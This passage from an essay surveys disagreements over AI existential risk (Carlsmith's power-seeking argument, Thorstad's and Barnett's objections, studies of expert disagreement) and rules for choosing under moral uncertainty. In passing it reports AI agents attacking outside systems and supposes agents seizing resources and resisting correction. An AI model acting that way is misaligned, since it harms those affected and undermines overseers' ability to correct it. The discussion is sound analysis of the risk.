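Some evidence already supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of that progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when perplexity stays fixed, publicly downloadable models still improve about half as fast as the best such models do overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

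That might be a reason to add other measures, or to decide that halving the speed is good enough. Either way, Altman and Kaplan can settle much of their disagreement with data, but they can't choose the first limit from data alone. Altman and Brockman left that limit open, along with who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The right limit depends partly on how much risk is worth accepting for AI's benefits, and Ben and Dan would disagree about that.

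### How likely is the catastrophe?

Other critics doubt the danger itself. A well-known argument for it comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out in six steps. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
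3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Critics of the aim can accept the first five steps on the list and reject the sixth, because they either think it is no loss if future generations never exist or would welcome AI as humanity's heir. Critics of the strategy reject one of the first five steps, and in doing so they are making a prediction.

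Thorstad focuses on the third and fourth steps. The usual defense of them is that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will seek it. He replies that money would help with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The fifth step requires an AI to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Slight misalignment, such as valuing green tea a little too highly, is no reason to expect an AI to take over the world.

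Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove the point mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that if we shuffle an agent's values among the possible outcomes, most of the resulting agents would do best by keeping their options open, which they can't do once someone shuts them down. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder. He values helping her most. If we shuffled his four values at random, a crime would rank highest three times in four, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become a criminal. His upbringing made those other values unlikely, and he thinks good training could do the same for an AI.

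This is a strong objection to the proof, since the number of possible bad values is little evidence of which values training produces. His evidence that AI systems will turn out well is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently when pursuing a task. Thorstad says no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to supporting the argument, and his examples include a program that collected keys when it should have opened chests. OpenAI's agents did something much more worrying when they attacked outside systems, though they were still nowhere near taking permanent control of the world.

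Even if Thorstad is right that the leading arguments fail, that doesn't show the risk is low. He is suitably modest in concluding that doubts about the risk may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive as causes.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations can adapt will slow this change more than any limit on what AI can do. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. If they are right, people will have more time to notice and fix problems. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to rely on many defences, with alignment as only one of them, and to give far more attention to making society resilient.

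Critics of the strategy do not say that extinction would be acceptable or that future people don't count. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's values but accepted these critics' forecast would probably agree with them about what to do.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

Critics often combine moral and factual objections, as Matthew Barnett does in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He argues that AIs would replace humanity instead of leaving the universe empty, but he also makes several claims that are unrelated to the value of AI civilisations. The table sorts his main claims and, assuming for now that only people alive today count, shows which ones he could drop and still oppose a delay.

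| Claim | Kind | Could he drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI would save or improve billions of lives | Factual | No |
| AI is very unlikely to cause extinction | Factual | Yes, if delay wouldn't make AI safer |
| Delay wouldn't make AI much safer | Strategic | Yes, if extinction is unlikely enough |
| Nobody can predict the effects of delay over billions of years | Factual | Yes |
| If AIs replaced humanity, the loss would not be astronomical | Moral and factual | Yes |
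| People should be free to innovate unless there is a good reason to stop them | Moral | Yes |

For people alive today, a year's delay has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If the total risk is smaller than that, even a delay that eliminated it would lose more lives than it saved. If the risk is 20 per cent but delay doesn't reduce it, delay only causes deaths. So Barnett needs only the claim about benefits and either the claim that the risk is small or the claim that delay doesn't reduce it.

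Barnett needs a stronger argument against someone who counts future generations. He says that delay would not "meaningfully" lower the risk, but a small reduction could be enough for a longtermist. He cites Bostrom's figure of more than 10²³ future lives, which implies that a reduction of one in a million would save more than 10¹⁷ lives in expectation. To answer this objection, Barnett has to show that delay is no more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, that its distant effects are too unpredictable to count, or that a future run by AIs would be about as good as one run by humans.

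He also replied in the comments that preventing a takeover now may only postpone the day when humans lose control. The commenter Denkenberger answered that even if there is a 99 per cent chance that humans eventually lose control, the remaining 1 per cent still leaves astronomical stakes. Denkenberger is right about the arithmetic, since a hundredth of 10¹⁷ lives is 10¹⁵.

Barnett's strategic claim deserves the most scrutiny because, if it is true, much else becomes unnecessary. He points out that cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. That is a good reason not to expect much from years of abstract thought. But learning this way requires people to survive the early failures, and it is disputed whether anyone would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence. The commenter titotal also noted that people find it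 harder to adapt when change is very fast. Amodei shares Barnett's premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

Barnett says that delaying AI by a year would clearly be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but a decade's delay for one point would not. Anyone who accepts both judgements can settle a disagreement with him about delay by estimating its effects. A longtermist who would gladly accept a decade's delay for a one-point reduction disagrees with him about the aim.

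### What do people actually disagree about?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much of the debate is about values. They used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, including those the guest left unstated. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

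On existential risk, the speakers reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and found contradictions in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others. If the two sides were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two columns below would match.

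| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.1% | 5.5% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about forecasts or cause and effect, and only one in nine is about values. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be real, but that sample was small.

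People often leave their values unstated, so a transcript might hide a moral dispute. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that a very different project reached the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute had small groups of experts, some worried about AI and others sceptical, work through their disagreements over several months. The participants hardly converged, and their differences came mainly from forecasts and rival ideas about how AI will develop rather than from moral conflict.

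Both projects compared people who think a catastrophe is likely with people who think it is unlikely, so it isn't surprising that they found disagreements about what will happen. Most of the moral critics in this debate don't fit either description. A contractualist or a supporter of bed nets may agree that the risk of extinction is 5 per cent and still put something else first, and neither project was designed to find that disagreement. Guests on a technology podcast are also an unusual group. The studies give good reason to think that experts who argue about whether AI will kill everyone mostly share the aim of preventing it. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would make it a priority, and the American surveys in which respondents ranked extinction below healthcare and education suggest that many would not.

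### Strange allies

We can't infer what people value from the policies they support. Scher and colleagues say that people who don't worry about misaligned AI may still favour a halt, because it would also reduce unemployment, misuse and the risk of war.

| Who | Main aim | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Prevent extinction | Halt |
| Gebru and Torres | Protect people whom AI companies harm now | Halt |
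| A successionist who thinks today's AIs would be bad heirs | Replace humanity with something better | Halt, for now |
| Amodei | Prevent a catastrophe and gain AI's benefits | Build, but more slowly |
| Barnett | Help people alive today | Build faster |
| Someone with Barnett's aim who thinks delay would greatly lower the risk | Help people alive today | Halt, for now |

People with different aims can stay allied as long as their predictions hold. The successionist would leave the coalition once somebody learned how to build an AI worthy of succeeding humanity, which is when someone loyal to humanity might want the halt most. Gebru and Torres could stay even if researchers solved alignment, since a perfectly obedient AI could still concentrate power in a few companies.

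### What would change their minds?

Critics of the strategy can often say what would make them switch. Irving's paused company would resume if its rivals carried on. Lifland would give up on a long pause if China refused every deal, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Advocates of a ban would have much less reason to want one if researchers had a reliable way to align systems more capable than people. These conditions can be hard to check, and a company with a lot of money at stake may be slow to notice when they are met.

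People who doubt the risk should respond to evidence about how AI systems behave and how fast society adopts them. Thorstad would need to see why a well-trained system would want enough power to disempower everyone, so further incidents in which AI agents seize resources and resist correction should worry him more than another theorem would. Kapoor and colleagues plan to study whether AI can speed up its own development and what slows AI's spread. If companies began to reorganise within weeks around each new model, their forecast would look much less secure. Months of discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had little effect, which suggests that arguments alone will rarely be enough to change people's minds.

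Some critics reject the aim because they think that people who never exist lose nothing, or that one person's happiness can't make up for another's agony. No experiment can show them wrong, so changing such a critic's mind about the aim takes a moral argument, such as a case in which her view implies something she can't accept. But facts may still change her mind about policy. A donor who counts only the living should switch from bed nets to AI safety if she learns that AI safety saves more lives per dollar. Someone who cares only about suffering should want humanity to survive if the AIs that would otherwise take over would cause more suffering than humanity would.

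## How should someone choose who is unsure which moral view is right?

A donor who counts only the living knows what she values, and so does one who cares only about suffering. Many people are less sure, because they find several moral views plausible and each has implications they can't accept. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral view is correct, as distinct from being unsure of the facts. Some of them think that such a person should simply do what the correct view requires, even if she can't tell which view that is. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call this answer "singularly unhelpful". (An axiology is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse.)

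### One donor, three views, three rules

Suppose a donor with $1 billion is 50 per cent confident in a narrow person-affecting view, 20 per cent confident in the total view and 30 per cent confident in a suffering-focused view. She has three options, with invented numbers:

- health programmes, which would save 200,000 lives
- refuges where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, which would lower the chance of extinction by one in 40,000 but save hardly anyone now alive
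- fail-safe AI research, which would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 50,000 and also make AI less likely to cause extreme suffering if it goes wrong.

The table shows how good each option is on each view. One unit is the value of saving one person alive today, and the total view's figures assume 10¹⁶ future lives. For now, the suffering-focused figures cover only this century.

| View | Credence | Health programmes | Refuges | Fail-safe AI research |
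|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 50% | 200,000 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Total | 20% | 200,000 | 250 billion | 200 billion |
| Suffering-focused | 30% | 100,000 | −1 million | 1 million |

The simplest rule is to follow the view she thinks is most likely. That is the person-affecting view, so she funds the health programmes. But this rule can give odd results when views come in several versions. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone who is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism, divided equally between ten versions of it, and 10 per cent sure of egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent, so she should be selfish under this rule, although she is 90 per cent sure that this is wrong. Choosing the option that is most likely to be right would avoid this, but it would still ignore how much is at stake on each view.

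Another rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a view supports it. For each option, the donor multiplies each figure in the table by her credence in the view and adds up the results, just as she would with uncertain facts. The health programmes score 170,000, the AI research about 40 billion and the refuges about 50 billion. She therefore chooses the refuges, even though they are the worst option on views that together have 80 per cent of her credence.

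The third approach is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) proposed as a metaphor he thought roughly right. The donor imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, here 50, 20 and 30, and does what the delegates would agree on. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They all have a reason to compromise, because they think even a view with few delegates could spoil the result for the rest.

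If each party votes for its first choice, the delegates expect a 50 per cent chance of health programmes, a 20 per cent chance of refuges and a 30 per cent chance of AI research. That is worth 148,000 units to the person-affecting delegates and 110 billion to the total-view delegates. If all the delegates agree to vote for the AI research instead, those values rise to 160,000 and 200 billion. The suffering-focused delegates also gain, because the AI research is their first choice, so the donor funds it.

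A parliament also has problems. If three views each have a third of the delegates, one majority might prefer health programmes to refuges, another refuges to AI research, and a third AI research to health programmes. The donor's choices between pairs of options would then be inconsistent. Newberry and Ord add that if the delegates decide one question at a time, they can't concede something they care little about in return for something they care about a lot. If they decide everything at once, nobody can work out what they would agree on.

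### Why the total view tends to win

Under the second rule, the donor should build the refuges because so much is at stake on the total view. She should still build them if her credence in the total view fell from 20 per cent to 1 per cent and the person-affecting view gained the difference. The same holds for any credence in the total view above about one in 70,000.

Greaves and Ord show that this is a general pattern. They compare the total view with several rivals, including the average view, on which only average well-being matters, and two person-affecting views. In one of their cases, people can make themselves slightly better off by accepting a risk of extinction. As the number of possible future people grows, the expected loss on the total view grows without limit, but the gain on each rival view never exceeds a fixed amount. So if someone has any credence in the total view, she should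 do what it recommends when the number of possible future people is large enough.

They also check whether realistic futures are large enough for a small credence in the total view to settle the choice. Suppose everyone alive gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Humanity can otherwise expect to last a million years, with seven billion people in each century. The benefit on the total view is 99 times as large as the loss on a person-affecting view. Someone unsure between the two should support the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1 per cent of her credence in the person-affecting view. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, one in 100 million is enough.

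The view that prevails may be a critical-level view, a variant of the total view on which adding a person makes the world better only if her well-being is above a certain level. Greaves and Ord show that someone with 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical level of 50 units should act as if the level were 10. If most future lives would be below that level, then by the same reasoning, that person should prefer a future with fewer people.

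### Can anyone compare the stakes?

The donor can add up the figures in the table only if they are on a common scale. The total and person-affecting views agree on the value of saving someone already alive, which gives her a natural unit for both. Jonas's rule that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity is much harder to put on that scale, because it doesn't imply how many lost lives would be as bad as breaking it.

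One solution is to treat every view equally by scoring its worst option as 0 and its best as 1. The AI research then scores 0.86, the health programmes 0.67 and the refuges 0.20, so the total view no longer determines the choice. Greaves and Ord accept that it is unclear whether the total view would dominate in practice on scales of this kind. But these scores depend on which options are available. If the donor can no longer build refuges, the AI research and the health programmes tie at 0.5 each, even though neither has changed.

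The example was also unfair to the suffering-focused view, because it included suffering only in this century but included a billion years of happiness under the total view. Suppose that over the whole future, the refuges are worth −250 billion on the suffering-focused view, the exact opposite of their value on the total view, and that the AI research is worth 50 billion, because it prevents enough of the worst futures to make up for the suffering that survival adds. The refuges then have an expected value of −25 billion and the AI research 55 billion, so the refuges go from best to worst.

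Rozendal (2019) argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that asymmetric views have unlimited stakes, as the total view does. Greaves and Ord had said that a rival could avoid being outweighed by the total view only if its preference for risking extinction grew without limit as the future got larger, and they doubted that any serious view met this condition. A view that counts miserable lives but not happy ones seems to meet it, provided some fixed share of future people will be miserable. If the stakes on the two views are equal and opposite, whether the donor should count survival as good depends on which view she has more confidence in. If her confidence in the suffering-focused view fell from 30 per cent to 19, the refuges would go from very bad to very good, and few people know their own confidence that precisely.

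Many people also object that a small credence in a moral view shouldn't decide everything, which is a form of the worry about fanaticism. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is good should not determine how anyone lives. But they think an honest inquirer should have at least 1 per cent credence in the total view or its relatives, and they point out that people sensibly insure their homes against less likely events. They still don't think it's unreasonable to reject the rule.

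The comparison with insurance is only partly fair. A homeowner has no doubt that a fire would be bad, so she is protecting something she already values, whereas our donor would be spending everything on an option that she probably ought to regard as the worst of the three. I think a rule that requires this when her credence in the total view is one in 70,000 is flawed, though at 20 per cent the view surely deserves considerable influence.

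### Does every goal need a future?

If nearly all moral views supported reducing existential risk, nobody would need a rule for choosing between them. *Existential risk as common cause* argues that many of them do. Someone who thinks that art is all that makes life worth living should want to prevent extinction, because there is no art if everyone is dead. The essay says the same of well over a hundred other values, including friendship, knowledge, justice and religion. According to the essay, this shows only that preventing extinction is good. For it to be the top priority, extinction must also be fairly likely, and people must be able to make it less likely.

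Its author first thought that the argument would be especially persuasive to people with a lot of moral uncertainty, but changed his or her mind. The argument covers people who are unsure which good things to promote. It doesn't cover people who are unsure whether morality is about promoting good things at all. Partly following the essay's own list of exceptions, the argument fails or is much weaker for:

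- people who put suffering first, or who think human life does more harm than good
- people who think values are there to be honoured, not promoted (someone can keep her own promises without trying to maximise the number of promises kept over the next million years)
- people whose strongest duties are to their family, their neighbours or the victims of an injustice
- people with narrow person-affecting views, unless the risk to those now alive is high enough (the essay suggests that 1 per cent over a lifetime might be)
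- Epicureans, who think that death is not bad for the person who dies
- people who want enough of something, not as much of it as possible
- egoists and nihilists
- people who reject expected value as a guide to moral choices, or who are almost certain that nobody can change the risk
- successionists, and anyone else who thinks AIs could achieve what matters without us.

The last exception makes the argument weaker for AI than for asteroids. If knowledge is what matters, a civilisation of AIs might discover far more than we would. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a future makes cruelty and injustice possible as well as friendship. The author replied that most people expect the good to outweigh the bad. That may be true, but the argument then depends on a forecast and on how someone weighs suffering against happiness.

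### Dividing the money

Some funders give each view a share of the budget. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, divides its money between "worldviews", meaning sets of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. This lets a funder support both bed nets and AI safety without deciding which is better.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find this approach attractive in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, but show how it can fail. In their example, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and antinatalism, which favours a contraception charity. If she gives half her money to each, the gifts cancel out, because one adds as many births as the other prevents. Both theories give her some reason to buy malaria nets, so she would do better to spend everything on those. Kaczmarek and colleagues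 therefore think the theories should bargain before she spends the money.

A donor could make Jane's mistake with AI. If torn between a person-affecting view that favours an early launch of superintelligence and the total view, which favours a long delay, the donor might fund opposing campaigns that cancel out. It would be better to fund research that makes the launch safer whenever it happens. Dividing resources also can't settle an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to launch a superintelligence.

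Rethink Priorities, a US research non-profit, has built a Moral Parliament Tool in which users choose their credences in different moral views, a set of charitable projects and a rule for combining the views. Its researchers modelled one parliament on the effective altruism movement, making two-thirds of the delegates utilitarians of some kind. They then tried different rules while keeping the moral views and the facts the same. Following the most likely view favoured projects against global catastrophes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided the money between AI and the welfare of farmed shrimp, a ranked vote favoured the shrimp, and bargaining spread the money most widely.

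How a donor handles uncertainty between outlooks can greatly change where her money goes. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a donor with $10 million who gives 20 per cent credence to taking estimates of the far future at face value. She gives the other 80 per cent to an outlook with the same values that mostly ignores the most optimistic 2.5 per cent of outcomes. If she divides the money by credence, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to a fund for preventing pandemics. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, the pandemic fund gets everything.

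The model's AI fund scores about 10³⁰ at face value but about −3 × 10³¹ on the sceptical outlook, which leaves out the best outcomes, so the possible harm outweighs the good. At the same credences, its expected score is about −2 × 10³¹, far below that of the health charities. The two outlooks differ about risk, not about whose lives count, but the example shows that models people use to decide where to donate can produce enormous numbers with opposite signs.

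Rethink Priorities launched a fund based on this model in May 2026. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the fund averages the results of six rules, weighted by the researchers' confidence in each. Its recommendations draw on 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight. In reply to a reader, Rethink Priorities agreed that it can make a big difference if a worldview gives even a little weight to effects more than 500 years away. The fund is still small, and its first round distributed just over $700,000, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

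Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that someone who is unsure about both moral views and the rules for combining them probably shouldn't strongly favour any one of global health, animal welfare or preventing catastrophes. But averaging those rules is another way of combining moral views, and someone still has to choose the weights.

### Which AI work do several views support?

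A donor can avoid some of these problems by looking for work that does well on most of the views she takes seriously. The table gives my rough assessment of some common proposals.

| Work | Total | Person-affecting | Suffering-focused | Duty-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research that guards against the worst failures | For | For | For | Developers owe it to the people they endanger |
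| Alignment research that ignores those failures | For | For | Neutral or slightly for | Developers owe it to the people they endanger |
| Rules that make AI companies disclose risks and pay for harm | For, if they lower the risk | For, if they lower the risk | Probably for | For |
| A pause of ten years or more | For, if it lowers the risk | Often against | Unclear | For, if a launch would be too dangerous |
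| Refuges | For | Indifferent | Slightly against | Optional |
| Building superintelligence as fast as possible | Against | For, if delay does little for safety | Unclear | Against, without public consent |

Research that guards against the worst failures passes the test best. Liability and disclosure rules also do well, and many people who care mainly about present injustice support them. Refuges fail because almost all their value lies in the lives of future people. A long pause and a race both fail because the total and person-affecting views disagree about how much the people alive today should give up for safety.

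In the donor's parliament, the person-affecting delegates accepted the AI research, though it was not their first choice, because it would save 160,000 people now alive, nearly as many as the health programmes. If the research lowered the risk by only one in a million, it would save 8,000, and these delegates would insist on the health programmes. Whether AI safety is a good compromise therefore depends on how much the money reduces the risk.

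Agreement between moral views also does not protect against factual mistakes. If alignment research mainly helps companies release more dangerous systems sooner, it is a bad investment according to every view that seemed to support it. *Existential risk as common cause* warns that people should be suspicious when every argument they consider leads to the same conclusion, especially if they are trying to persuade themselves. A donor who finds that all her moral views favour the same research should therefore carefully examine the evidence that it works.
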